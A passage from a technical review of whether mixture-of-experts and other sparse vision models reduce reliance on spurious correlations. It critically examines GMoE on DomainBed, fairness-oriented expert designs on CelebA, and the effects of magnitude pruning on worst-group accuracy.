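|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 5 | 10,729 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world pictures | 65 | 15,588 |
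| TerraIncognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real-world pictures, sketches | 345 | 586,575 |

Researchers train on all domains but one and measure accuracy on the one left out. They repeat this for each domain and average the results.

In photographs, grey skin is a good cue for an elephant. A quick drawing has no grey skin, so a network that relied on it will fail. But the drawing also lacks shading, texture and background, and a network might fail because it can't recognise a trunk drawn as two lines. Drawings are also a different test from minority groups, which would show grey skin on another animal rather than remove it.

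Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, define separate measures for these two kinds of change. Let $z$ be a feature that doesn't determine the label, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities in training and testing. For features with a limited number of values, the measures are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12 \sum_{z \text{ in only one}} |p(z) - q(z)|, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac12 \sum_{z \text{ in both}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|.$$

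The first, diversity shift, measures how much of the data has features that occur only in training or only in testing. The second, correlation shift, measures how much the link between shared features and the label changes. Suppose the smile detector's training set has the 95% link between hair and smiling, its test set has no link, and black and blond hair are equally common in both. If we count only hair colour, the correlation shift is 0.45 and the diversity shift is 0. If a network trains on photographs and is tested on sketches, and we count only the style, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

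Ye, Li and colleagues estimated both quantities from real images. PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita had mostly diversity shift. Correlation shift was dominant in a modified CelebA and in Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose link between colour and label reverses at test time. None of the 15 training methods they tried was consistently better than ordinary training on both kinds of shift. Group DRO, for example, was less accurate than ordinary training on TerraIncognita (36.8% against 42.6%) but more accurate on Colored MNIST (32.5% against 29.9%). A method's accuracy on new domains therefore does not reliably predict how well it handles spurious correlations.

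The usual datasets for domain generalisation don't test well whether a model avoids spurious correlations. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) points out that the features specific to a domain generally don't correlate with the classes, and *Spawrious* (2023) that most DomainBed datasets contain no explicit spurious correlations. Avoiding such correlations may still be the goal of the field. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) defines domain generalisation as reducing their impact so that models work on unseen domains.

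*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) also reports that on many popular benchmarks, networks that do better on familiar domains generally do better on new ones. If harmful spurious correlations were common, some networks should gain on familiar images by using them and then lose on new ones. But *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies subsets of test images in widely used benchmarks where networks that do better on familiar domains do not generally do better on new ones. A network could therefore improve its average on a new domain and still do worse on the images where spurious correlations matter most.

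### GMoE and its cosine router

The best-known mixture of experts for this problem is GMoE (Generalizable Mixture-of-Experts), which Li, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners*. It is based on ViT-S/16, a small Vision Transformer with 12 blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between image patches, followed by a small dense network that processes each patch separately. In two of the later blocks, GMoE replaces the dense network with six experts that start as identical copies of it.

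The router selects two experts for each patch (token choice), so every patch reaches an expert, whereas the smile detector's routers could leave patches out.

Li and colleagues worried that a linear router, which uses an inner product like the smile detector's routers, would sort patches by style, because a patch from a clip-art elephant may look more like other clip art than like an elephant in a photograph. They used a cosine router instead, which scores expert $i$ by

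$$\frac{\langle e_i, Wx \rangle}{\tau\,\lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert Wx \rVert},$$

where $x$ is the patch, $W$ is a learned matrix, $e_i$ is a learned vector for the expert, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the router favours the highest score. They think of the vectors $e_i$ as a codebook of visual attributes, such as tusks or ears, against which the router compares each patch.

Dividing by the lengths leaves only the direction. Suppose a linear router gives two experts scores of 1 and 2, which become weights of 27% and 73%. Doubling the length of the patch's representation doubles both scores, and the weights become 12% and 88%. A cosine router's weights would stay the same. This should help if a new style mainly makes the representation longer or shorter. If the style also changes the representation's direction, a cosine router can still sort patches by style.

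The choice of router made a modest difference. The cosine router was better by 1.8 percentage points on TerraIncognita, 1.5 on OfficeHome and at most 0.4 on the other three datasets. GMoE beat the dense transformer on all five datasets with either router.

The placement of the experts mattered much more. When Li and colleagues put them in every second block, GMoE did worse than the dense transformer on all five datasets, scoring 62.2% against 72.2% on OfficeHome. They attribute this to networks representing visual attributes mainly in their later blocks. Another possible explanation is that adding untrained routers disrupts a pretrained network, and six disrupt it more than two.

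### Which rule suits the architecture?

Li and colleagues justify the design with a theory called algorithmic alignment, which estimates how easily a network can learn a rule. Suppose that the network has $n$ modules and that the rule splits into $n$ steps, one for each module. If module $i$ needs $M_i$ training examples to learn its step, the alignment value is

$$n \cdot \max_i M_i.$$

Despite the name, a lower value means the rule suits the network better. With three modules that need 200, 500 and 1,000 examples, the value is 3,000.

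Theorem 1 applies this to a training set in which two rules both give the right label for every image. On new images, the core rule is still nearly always right and the spurious rule is nearly always wrong. This is like Waterbirds without its minority groups. The theorem has two parts:

- If the core rule's alignment value is no larger than the number of training images, the network will be right on nearly all test images.
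- If the spurious rule's alignment value is no larger than the number of training images, the network will be wrong on nearly all of them.

An architecture can therefore help or harm, depending on which rule it suits. Li and colleagues argue that only one of the two conditions can hold if the required precision is high enough. This would rule out the contradiction that would arise if both held, as might seem possible with enough images.

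The proof makes the strong assumption that each module trains on the correct intermediate answers for the rule in question. Ordinary training supplies only the final label, and choosing the intermediate answers amounts to choosing the rule. Li and colleagues call the assumption impractical, but note that earlier experiments found the same pattern without it.

Their experiment supports the two-sided conclusion. They made artificial examples with two features that each predicted the label. One was a value at a fixed position, which suits a fully connected network, and the other was a pattern that could appear in different patches, which suits a convolutional network. Each network learned the feature that suited it and failed completely when that feature pointed to the wrong class.

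Li and colleagues then made both features less reliable. When the two were about equally reliable, the fully connected network still learned the feature that suited its architecture. When the other feature was much more reliable, the network started with the one that suited it but sometimes switched after longer training. They conclude that stopping training early can help when the architecture suits the core rule. By the same reasoning, stopping early would do harm when the architecture suits the spurious one.

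### When the spurious rule is also conditional

Theorem 2 concerns rules made of conditional statements, such as "if this patch shows a tusk, check its curve; if it shows an ear, check its size". A mixture of experts can assign the "if" to the router and each branch to an expert. With $N$ experts, at least as many as there are branches, and one expert selected per patch, the alignment value is

$$(N+1)\cdot\max(\text{examples for the hardest branch},\ \text{examples for the router}).$$

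If there are fewer experts than branches, some experts have to learn several branches. Adding experts helps at first because each has less to learn, but once there are as many experts as branches, each extra expert only increases the factor $N+1$.

The conditional rule in Theorem 2 can be spurious rather than core. Suppose the network trains on pictures from four wildlife cameras, each of which mostly photographs a different animal. A spurious rule would be "if the picture is from camera A, answer coyote; if it is from camera B, answer rabbit", and so on. The router only has to recognise the camera, and each expert only has to give a fixed answer. The table applies the formula to invented figures, treating the dense network as a mixture with one expert.

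| Rule | Dense network | Four experts |
|---|---|---|
| Core rule with four branches | 2 × 10,000 = 20,000 | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 |
| Spurious rule without branches | 2 × 500 = 1,000 | 5 × 500 = 2,500 |
| Spurious rule with four branches | 2 × 2,000 = 4,000 | 5 × 300 = 1,500 |

If only the core rule has branches, the mixture helps the core rule more than the spurious one. The core rule needs 20 times as many examples as the spurious rule in the dense network, but only twice as many in the mixture. If both rules have branches, the mixture makes both easier to learn, and the core rule's advantage can disappear. In this example, the core rule needs 5 times as many examples as the spurious rule in the dense network and 3.3 times as many in the mixture. If the router needed only 100 examples to learn the spurious rule, and the experts needed no more than that, the core rule would need 10 times as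 many examples as the spurious rule in the mixture. Conditional computation therefore doesn't always favour the core rule.

### Results on DomainBed

Li and colleagues trained GMoE and the dense transformer without any special method for new domains. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the held-out domains.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Dense ViT-S/16 | GMoE | Gain over dense ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
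| PACS | 85.7 | 86.2 | 88.1 | +1.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 79.7 | 80.2 | +0.5 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 | +2.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 | 42.0 | 48.5 | +6.5 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 47.3 | 48.7 | +1.4 |

The average gain is about 2.5 points, but without TerraIncognita it would be about 1.5. On OfficeHome and DomainNet, switching from ResNet-50 to a dense transformer helped much more than adding experts did.

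Of the five datasets, TerraIncognita is the most relevant to spurious backgrounds. Its cameras are fixed, so pictures from one location have much the same scenery, and a network could learn that scenery as a cue for the animals common there. GMoE's large gain on this dataset might therefore mean that it relied less on the background.

However, the dense transformer was unusually weak here, scoring more than five points below an ordinary ResNet-50. GMoE closed that gap but finished only 1.3 points above the ResNet. ResNet-50 reached 50.0% with SWAD and 50.4% with MIRO, two training methods designed for new domains, and both scores were higher than GMoE's. A ResNet-50 with better pretraining also beat GMoE, scoring 49.9% with ordinary training.

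GMoE's lead over the dense transformer also shrank when Li and colleagues trained both with other methods. On TerraIncognita, the lead was 4.2 points with Fish, 2.2 with SWAD and 1.5 with Fishr. If the experts had solved a background problem that these methods don't address, the lead should have been more stable.

A new location also brings new scenery, which a classifier may not associate with the wrong animal. Average accuracy there can't separate errors caused by relying on the background from errors caused by the difficulty of seeing an animal in unfamiliar surroundings. A better test would put animals common at one training location in front of scenery from another.

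### Training on a single domain

A network trained on several domains can learn which features are useful in all of them. Li and colleagues removed this advantage by training on one DomainNet domain and testing on the other five. They report that GMoE trained on paintings did 42.3% better than ResNet-50 on the other domains.

That figure is an average of relative gains. On quick drawings, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 5.3%, which counts as a 141% gain although the network still got nearly all of them wrong. The dense transformer had already achieved most of the improvement, and GMoE's accuracy on the new domains was on average about 0.5 percentage points higher.

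Li and colleagues repeated the test with each of the other five domains as the training domain. Across all 30 pairs of training and test domains, GMoE beat the dense transformer by an average of about 0.6 percentage points. On new images from the training domain, the average gain was about 0.7 points. In percentage points, the experts helped about as much with familiar kinds of images as with new ones, which looks more like a small general improvement than a special ability to handle new domains.

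### Which experts processed the background?

To find out what the experts had specialised in, Li and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species with 15 body parts marked in each. They made three more domains by redrawing the photographs in different artistic styles. After training GMoE on these images, they took the nine patches nearest to each body part and recorded which expert the router ranked first.

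The router usually sent similar parts to the same expert. In one example, it sent the wings, beak and tail to expert 3 and the legs to expert 4. The pattern was mostly the same when the picture was redrawn in another style, which is good evidence that the router wasn't simply sorting patches by style.

GMoE sent the background patches to experts 0 and 2. This separated much of the background from the bird, but the model still processed both, and the later attention layers could combine them again. An expert that receives mostly background might learn to recognise scenery that accompanies a particular species. Switching off experts 0 and 2 and measuring the change in accuracy would help show how much the predictions depended on them.

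GMoE was also much more accurate than the other networks on these birds. On one of the artistic styles, it scored 83.1%, against 64.3% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But GMoE was compared only with ResNet-50 networks, not with a dense transformer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

### Other explanations for the gains

GMoE has 33.8 million parameters and the dense transformer has 21.7 million, although they need almost the same computation per image. Some of GMoE's gain may come from its extra parameters. A dense transformer with 33.8 million parameters, or a GMoE that assigns patches to experts at random, would be a useful control.

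Pretraining is less of a problem when comparing GMoE with the dense transformer than with ResNet-50, because GMoE and the transformer started from the same pretrained weights. With better pretraining, an ordinary ResNet-50 improved by 4.1 points on DomainNet and 1.5 on PACS, though GMoE still beat it on every dataset except TerraIncognita.

The size of the gains also depends on how the reported network is chosen. The results above are for networks chosen using validation images from the training domains. When Li and colleagues held out a whole extra domain for this choice, GMoE still beat the dense transformer on all five datasets. Its lead fell from 1.9 to 0.5 points on PACS and from 6.5 to 4.8 on TerraIncognita, but grew on VLCS and DomainNet.

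### Later results

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compares GMoE with two newer mixtures, DynMoE and OMoE, and with the paper's own network, MESSI. DynMoE adjusts its use of experts automatically, and OMoE pushes its experts to produce different outputs. All four use a small transformer of the same size.

| Network | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
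|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ViT-S/16 | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 |
| GMoE | 87.3 | 73.5 | 48.2 | 47.8 |
| DynMoE | 85.2 | 73.4 | 44.5 | 45.9 |
| OMoE | 87.1 | 73.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 |
| MESSI | 90.9 | 76.1 | 49.3 | 48.6 |

GMoE scores 0.3 to 0.9 points lower than in the original paper but still beats the dense transformer on all four datasets. Its lead on DomainNet is only 0.5 points, about the size of the standard error. The dense transformer's scores match the original paper exactly, including their standard errors, so Nguyen, Tran and colleagues probably copied them. If so, differences in training could account for some of the smaller gaps.

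Adding experts doesn't always help. Of the two newer mixtures, DynMoE did worse than the dense transformer on PACS and DomainNet, and OMoE did worse on DomainNet. Both beat the dense transformer on TerraIncognita, where it was weakest.

MESSI, which uses soft gating with six experts, had the highest score in each column. It also has extra loss terms, one of which makes an expert represent a class similarly in the domains where it handles that class. Without those terms, the same network scored 89.1% on PACS, still higher than GMoE's 87.3%. MESSI places its experts after the transformer rather than inside it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of soft versus sparse routing. But it does show that a mixture can do well on new domains while using all its experts.

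## Does the router itself learn the spurious attribute, and can experts be designed to prevent it?

GMoE's router sent similar parts of a bird to the same expert even when the artistic style changed, so a router can learn features that carry over to new kinds of images. But a router could also learn a spurious attribute from the training labels. On CelebA, one router's weights differed between demographic groups. Extra losses, group labels and edits after training have all reduced errors in minority groups, but there's little evidence that routing alone does.

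### What vision routers respond to

Vision routers can respond to what a patch shows, the kind of image it comes from or its position in the picture. In *Mixture of Experts for Image Classification*, Videau, Leite and colleagues (2024) trained transformers and ConvNeXts (a type of convolutional network) with sparse experts on ImageNet. In a small transformer with eight experts, the first three expert layers used most experts about equally for every class. In the last three expert layers, some experts mainly processed photographs of animals and others photographs of objects. In a ConvNeXt, some experts mainly processed the borders of the picture and others the centre.

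A router that sorted image patches by position could separate much of the background from the bird in Waterbirds without recognising either. The experts would still process both, as they do in GMoE.

Videau and colleagues also tried a cosine router like GMoE's. A small transformer with this router scored 41.6% on a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, compared with 43.2% with a linear router and 43.4% for the dense network. The cosine router's advantage on new domains in GMoE therefore didn't appear here.

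*MoE-ViE* (2026) describes a finer division in a network with many small experts. In a picture of a dog, one expert mainly processed the ears and another the eyes and nose. In a picture of a meal, one processed the plate and another the food. Another expert processed the background in both pictures, and a shared expert received every patch. If cakes in the training data always came on the same kind of plate, the plate would be a spurious feature. Giving the plate a separate expert wouldn't make the network ignore it, though it might make the problem easier to find.

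Routing usually becomes more specific to classes in deeper layers, even when the router and experts aren't trained together. *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (2025) splits the layers of a trained dense transformer into experts. Each class uses many experts halfway through the network but clearly favours a few in the last layer. The dense network presumably learned these distinctions before it was split. If it had also learned to use gender as a cue for hair colour, the extracted experts would probably inherit that too.

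Charts of the classes an expert receives can mislead readers about what the expert does, though researchers often rely on them, as Rokah and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained a sparse mixture of experts to match altered copies of the same photograph, without class labels. Its router mostly separated living things from objects. They then bypassed the router, sent every image through every expert and recorded how strongly each expert responded. On a more varied set of images, an expert that had seemed to specialise in deer responded most strongly to grainy textures, which the deer photographs happened to share.

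The researchers also had ratings of 1,854 objects on 66 properties, such as "metallic" or "animal-related", derived from people's judgements of similarity. In the network with four experts, these properties explained 42–54% of the variation in the router's scores but only 13–20% of the variation in the experts' responses, so the reason an image reaches an expert is a poor guide to what the expert does with it. The grain wasn't a spurious feature in the strict sense, because a strong response doesn't necessarily affect the final answer and this network had no labels to predict.

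### Gate weights on CelebA

In *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization*, Hwang (2026) looked for demographic attributes in a router's weights. A ResNet-18 turned each CelebA face into 512 numbers. The router used these numbers to compute four weights, and four small experts each used them to compute a score. The router used soft gating, not sparse routing, so it couldn't leave out any part of the picture.

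The average gate weights differed markedly between demographic groups. Some experts had large weights for certain groups, while others hardly contributed. Hwang calls this "routing-induced bias" and concludes that the gate had learned spurious correlations with attributes such as gender. The evidence is suggestive, but Hwang defines the groups by label and attribute together, so a gate that responded only to the label would also give these groups different weights. A better test would compare gate weights for men and women with the same label.

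Even a gate that responds to gender needn't increase errors. If a network gives men a certain label too rarely, an expert that handles mostly men could learn a lower threshold for that label, which might narrow the gap between men and women.

Hwang measured fairness by the equalised-odds gap, which is the average difference in accuracy between demographic groups within each class. For example, a network might correctly classify 92% of the women and 62% of the men labelled attractive, and 66% of the women and 90% of the men labelled unattractive. The differences are 30 and 24 points, so the gap is 27 points. A smaller gap means the network is fairer but not necessarily more accurate, since a network that classified only 60% of each group correctly would have a gap of zero.

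The table gives the gap in percentage points for an ordinary ResNet-18, for the plain mixture and for FAMoE, Hwang's corrected version.

| Label | Demographic attribute | ResNet-18 | Plain experts | FAMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Gender | 27.8 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| Attractive | Age | 16.8 | 22.4 | 8.3 |
| Big nose | Gender | 17.6 | 16.0 | 4.5 |
| Big nose | Age | 14.7 | 14.1 | 3.3 |

Plain experts had mixed results on fairness. With them, the gender gap for attractiveness fell by more than half, but the age gap rose by a third. The gaps for big noses hardly changed. Hwang writes that the plain mixture's gap of 13.3 indicates that experts alone do not improve fairness, but the gender gap for attractiveness is an exception.

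It's hard to know how much of this is real. Hwang gives one figure per setting, with no error bars or repeated runs. Hwang marks the plain mixture as re-implemented but not the ResNet-18, so the ResNet-18 figures probably come from earlier papers, where training may have differed. Plain training doesn't use gender or age, so the two attractiveness rows should describe much the same network, except for when training was stopped. Adding experts could have made that network rely less on gender and more on age, but chance or a difference in training is at least as likely an explanation.

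The choice of stopping point used group labels even for the plain mixture. Hwang selected the network with the lowest validation score on

$$\text{gap} + 0.5\,(1 - \text{accuracy}).$$

The reported scores combine a gap in percentage points with an accuracy written as a fraction. A gap of 13.3 points and an accuracy of 81.0% give $13.3 + 0.095$, or about 13.4. If the selection used the same units, accuracy had almost no effect on it.

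### What reduced the gap

FAMoE adds two corrections to the plain mixture. The first is group reweighting, which needs a group label for every training image. The second is a loss term that rewards the gate for spreading its weight over the experts. For gate weights $g_1, \dots, g_4$, it uses the entropy

$$H(g) = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} g_i \ln g_i,$$

and training subtracts a multiple of this from the loss.

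For attractiveness and gender, reweighting alone reduced the gap from 13.3 to 4.2, while accuracy fell from 81.0% to 79.6%. Adding the entropy term brought the gap to 4.1 and accuracy to 80.0%. Reweighting therefore accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the gap, and a difference of 0.1 between single runs is no evidence that the entropy term made the network fairer. Hwang didn't report a dense ResNet-18 with the same reweighting, so it's unclear whether the experts contributed anything.

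The entropy term is a weak way to separate experts from demographic groups. If the gate gives every woman the weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and every man 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.366, close to the maximum of 1.386, yet each person's gender can be read perfectly from the weights. At the maximum, the gate no longer routes at all, because every weight is 0.25 and every face gets the same average of the four experts.

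In three of the four settings, FAMoE had a smaller gap than every other correction method in Hwang's comparison. The exception was big noses and gender, where a method called SHaSAM had a gap of 3.3. On both big-nose tasks, FAMoE was about four points less accurate than the plain mixture.

### Experts at different depths

Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023), in *Partition-and-Debias*, designed experts for images with several unlabelled spurious features. They first trained a ResNet-18 on Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with seven spurious features, including colour, position and background texture. They then froze the network and trained small classifiers to detect these features from the output of each of its four main blocks. Texture was easiest to detect after the first block, while position and size were easiest after the last. They therefore placed one expert after each block.

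The full network contains two sets of ResNet-18 layers, one intended for core features and the other for spurious ones. Each expert has a main classifier for the label and a "bias classifier" that should pick up the spurious features. Training combines several losses:

- The bias classifiers' loss gives less weight to images they find hard, so they concentrate on features that are easy to learn.
- The main classifiers' loss gives more weight to images that the bias classifiers get wrong.
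- A diversity loss penalises neighbouring experts whose bias classifiers give similar answers.
- A swapping loss combines the core features of one image with the spurious features of another. The answer should stay the same when only the spurious features change, and should change when the core features do.
- An ordinary classification loss trains the gate, which gives each main classifier's answer a weight and adds them up.

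For the second item, let $L_b$ be the bias classifier's loss on an image and $L_m$ the main classifier's. The weight that fits the description is

$$\frac{L_b}{L_b + L_m}.$$

If the main classifier's loss is 0.5, the weight is 0.8 when the bias classifier's loss is 2 and about 0.17 when that loss is 0.1. The paper prints the formula with $L_m$ in the numerator, which is probably a misprint because it would favour the wrong images.

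These losses don't require group labels, but the method assumes that spurious features are easier to learn than core ones. If a core feature were easier, the bias classifiers would learn it instead. The method also requires some training images in which the correlation doesn't hold.

The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. In the first, third and fourth rows, the link between the spurious feature and the label holds for 95% of the training images, and in the second row it holds for almost all of them.

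| Dataset | Spurious features | ResNet-18 | Best of five other correction methods | Partition-and-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | Seven, including colour and texture | 53.9 | 66.9 | 70.4 |
| BAR, pictures of actions | Place, such as a rock wall for climbing | 51.9 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
| Modified IMDB, young or old faces | Gender and glasses | 74.3 | 72.4 | 74.3 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia or not | Which of two collections the image is from | 56.8 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

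The method did much better than ordinary training on the first two datasets but no better on the face dataset. An existing single-model method did equally well on BAR. The gain on X-rays was about four points, but the ResNet-18 result has a standard deviation of two points.

On Biased MNIST, most of the improvement came from placing experts at several depths. The four experts and the gate, without the special losses, reached 67.5% accuracy, which accounts for 13.6 of the 16.6 points gained. Placing all the experts after the last block gave 52.1%, slightly below the ordinary ResNet-18. Using the reweighted losses without experts at several depths gave 44.1%.

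Li, Vo and Nakayama also trained a lipstick detector on CelebA. When they grouped the photographs by gender, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 26.0% to 32.7%. When they grouped them by heavy makeup, accuracy rose only from 26.2% to 27.9%. The method's standard deviations were 5 to 6 points, so neither improvement is certain, and it still misclassified more than two thirds of the worst group.

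### Editing the experts for blond men

Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, used experts to correct a classifier after training. Their layer computes

$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n W_n z,$$

where $z$ is the list of numbers that describes the image, $W_n$ is the weight matrix of expert $n$, and $a_n$ is the router's weight for that expert. The router can set some weights to exactly zero, but the layer doesn't select a fixed number of experts as top-1 or top-2 routing does.

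To use many experts without needing too many parameters, they built all the matrices from a shared set of smaller factors. With 128 experts, 768 inputs and 40 outputs, separate matrices would need about 3.9 million parameters, while the shared factors need about 0.48 million.

In a version of CLIP trained further on ImageNet, one of 32 experts handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. Experts became more specialised as their number grew from 32 to 1,024. When researchers switched off one expert at a time, the resulting loss of accuracy was more concentrated in a single class in models with more experts. This test is better evidence than a routing chart because it measures the expert's effect on the answer.

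Next, they trained CLIP on all 40 CelebA attributes with a final layer of 128 experts. This network recognised blond hair in only 40.9% of blond men. Their correction has two steps:

1. Pass the training photographs of blond men through the network and average the router's weights, giving the list $\bar a$.
2. For each new photograph with router weights $a$, add $\lambda\,\langle \bar a, a\rangle$ to the score for blond hair, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

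Suppose there are three experts, $\lambda$ is 3, and the average weights for blond men are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A new photograph with weights 0, 0.9 and 0.1 gets a boost of $3 \times 0.73$, or about 2.2. A photograph with weights 0.9, 0 and 0.1 gets a boost of 0.3.

If the second expert responds to men in general, a man with brown hair might get almost the same boost as a blond one. The network would then need less evidence of blond hair to classify a man as blond than to classify a woman as blond. This correction would compensate for the network's use of gender without removing it. It needs no retraining, and it needs group labels only for the training photographs used in the first step, not for new photographs.

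Oldfield and colleagues tested the same correction on old women, whom the network often misclassified as young. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Final layer and correction | Blond men | All, hair task | Old women | All, age task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 34.6 | 95.8 | 51.6 | 88.9 |
| Larger linear layer | 35.3 | 95.8 | 51.3 | 88.9 |
| 128 experts | 40.9 | 95.9 | 55.5 | 89.0 |
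| Experts, oversampling the minority | 65.5 | 95.8 | 66.9 | 89.0 |
| Experts, adversarial debiasing | 19.3 | 95.0 | 42.4 | 87.8 |
| Experts, same boost for everyone | 84.3 | 92.4 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Experts, boost by router weights | 84.7 | 94.9 | 86.6 | 84.7 |

The first three rows are the best evidence in these studies that an expert layer can by itself help a minority group. The expert layer, with 578,000 parameters, was 5.6 points better on blond men than the larger linear layer, with 827,000.

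The edit added another 43.8 points, but most of that gain didn't depend on the experts either, since giving everyone the same boost worked almost as well for blond men. Using the router's weights mainly reduced the accuracy lost on other people, raising overall accuracy from 92.4% to 94.9%.

Accuracy on the other groups still fell. Blond men are less than 1% of the photographs, so their improvement should add about 0.4 points to overall accuracy, if the test set has the same mix as the training set. Overall accuracy instead fell by 1.0 point, so losses in the other groups must have lowered it by about 1.4 points. On the age task, overall accuracy fell by 4.4 points, and a different group became the worst, at 75.6%.

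In *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024) train experts in a language model to capture different features and, after training, combine their predictions cautiously. They report that this makes the model more robust when shortcuts stop working.

### Several protected attributes at once

Unlike the three designs above, *FairSMOE* uses conventional sparse routing. It replaces the dense part of a transformer's last block with four experts and is designed to be fair across several attributes. On ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the attributes are age, sex and part of the body. On CelebA, they are gender, being chubby and having a goatee.

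The unmodified router for the skin photographs used much the same experts for every age, sex and body part. As the number of experts grew, more of them went almost unused. The similar routing for men and women contrasts with Hwang's finding, because it shows no obvious sign that the router learned gender. Averages over whole groups could still hide differences between patches or between images of the same disease.

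FairSMOE's router has an extra branch that predicts the protected attributes, with a loss intended to make the router's features uninformative about them. Training also assigns attributes to experts and adjusts the number of experts per attribute according to fairness on validation images, and all of these steps require attribute labels.

The table shows the CelebA results for four transformers. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by a fairness score that is higher when the network performs similarly across groups. MultiFair is a dense network trained with a data-augmentation method for fairness.

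| Transformer | Unmodified sparse mixture | MultiFair | FairSMOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | 83.3%, 0.752 | 85.0%, 0.774 | 86.0%, 0.787 |
| DeiT-Base | 83.9%, 0.743 | 85.5%, 0.764 | 86.7%, 0.803 |
| Swin-Small | 84.5%, 0.763 | 85.9%, 0.781 | 86.3%, 0.793 |
| Swin-Base | 85.0%, 0.774 | 86.2%, 0.792 | 87.0%, 0.809 |

The unmodified mixture was less accurate and less fair than MultiFair on every transformer, and again on ISIC2019. It was more accurate than Muffin, a method that combines dense networks, but less fair in every case. The comparison doesn't include the same transformers without experts or fairness methods, so it can't show whether sparse routing helped or harmed. The unmodified mixture also trained without the usual loss for balancing the experts' workloads, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

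On ISIC2019 with DeiT-Small, the new router alone raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.9% and the fairness score from 0.773 to 0.783. The new way of managing experts had a similar effect, and using both raised accuracy to 77.3% and the fairness score to 0.801.

### How much comes from routing?

The table separates the change due to adding experts from the change due to everything else. A negative change in the equalised-odds gap is an improvement.

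| Result | Change from adding experts | Further change | What produced the further change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for attractiveness and gender, Hwang | −14.5 | −9.2 | Mostly reweighting with group labels |
| Gap for attractiveness and age, Hwang | +5.6 | −14.1 | Reweighting and the entropy term |
| Accuracy on Biased MNIST, Li, Vo and Nakayama | +13.6 | +2.9 | Extra losses |
| Accuracy on chest X-rays, Li, Vo and Nakayama | +1.6 | +2.3 | Extra losses |
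| Accuracy on blond men, Oldfield and colleagues | +6.3 | +43.8 | An edit using group labels |
| CelebA accuracy with DeiT-Small, FairSMOE | Unknown | +2.8 | Attribute labels and extra losses |

Even the changes in the second column aren't all due to routing, because adding experts also adds parameters and separate classifiers. Replacing the router's weights with equal ones would help separate these effects. Li, Vo and Nakayama did this with their full method, and accuracy fell by only 2.6 points on both Biased MNIST and the X-rays. The third expert alone scored 70.7% on Biased MNIST, slightly more than the 70.4% from the gate's combination of all four. For that dataset, the depth of the experts mattered much more than how the gate weighted them.

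## Do other kinds of sparsity reduce reliance on spurious features?

Sparse routing leaves out experts or image patches. Researchers have also made image classifiers sparse by removing weights, using fewer layers and image locations, limiting the last layer to a few features, and splitting a network's internal features into many units that are mostly inactive. Removing the smallest weights doesn't filter out spurious features and can increase errors on the group the classifier does worst on. The other approaches have sometimes helped a lot, but usually when researchers had extra information about what to drop.

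### Removing the smallest weights

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to save memory and computation. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) used magnitude pruning to gradually remove 95% of a ResNet-18's weights during training. The network classified CelebA faces as blond or not blond. Its average accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table gives the error rate for each group.

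| Group | Dense | 95% pruned | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 62.65% | 67.92% | +5.3 | +8% |
| Blond women | 19.09% | 26.78% | +7.7 | +40% |
| Non-blond men | 0.93% | 1.39% | +0.5 | +50% |
| Non-blond women | 4.12% | 4.39% | +0.3 | +6% |

Worst-group accuracy fell from 37.4% to 32.1%, about four times as much as average accuracy did. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning preserves overall accuracy by doing worse on rare groups. They emphasise the 50% relative rise in errors on non-blond men, which they link to the rarity of blond men in the training set.

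But non-blond men aren't rare. They make up 41% of the training photographs, and the rise among them was only half a percentage point. A network that relied more on gender would also call fewer men blond, not more. Blond women, whose gender fits the correlation, lost more accuracy in percentage points than blond men did. The simplest explanation is that pruning made the network worse at recognising blond hair on anyone, perhaps because only 15% of the training photographs show it. That hurts the worst group, but it's weak evidence that the network relied more on gender.

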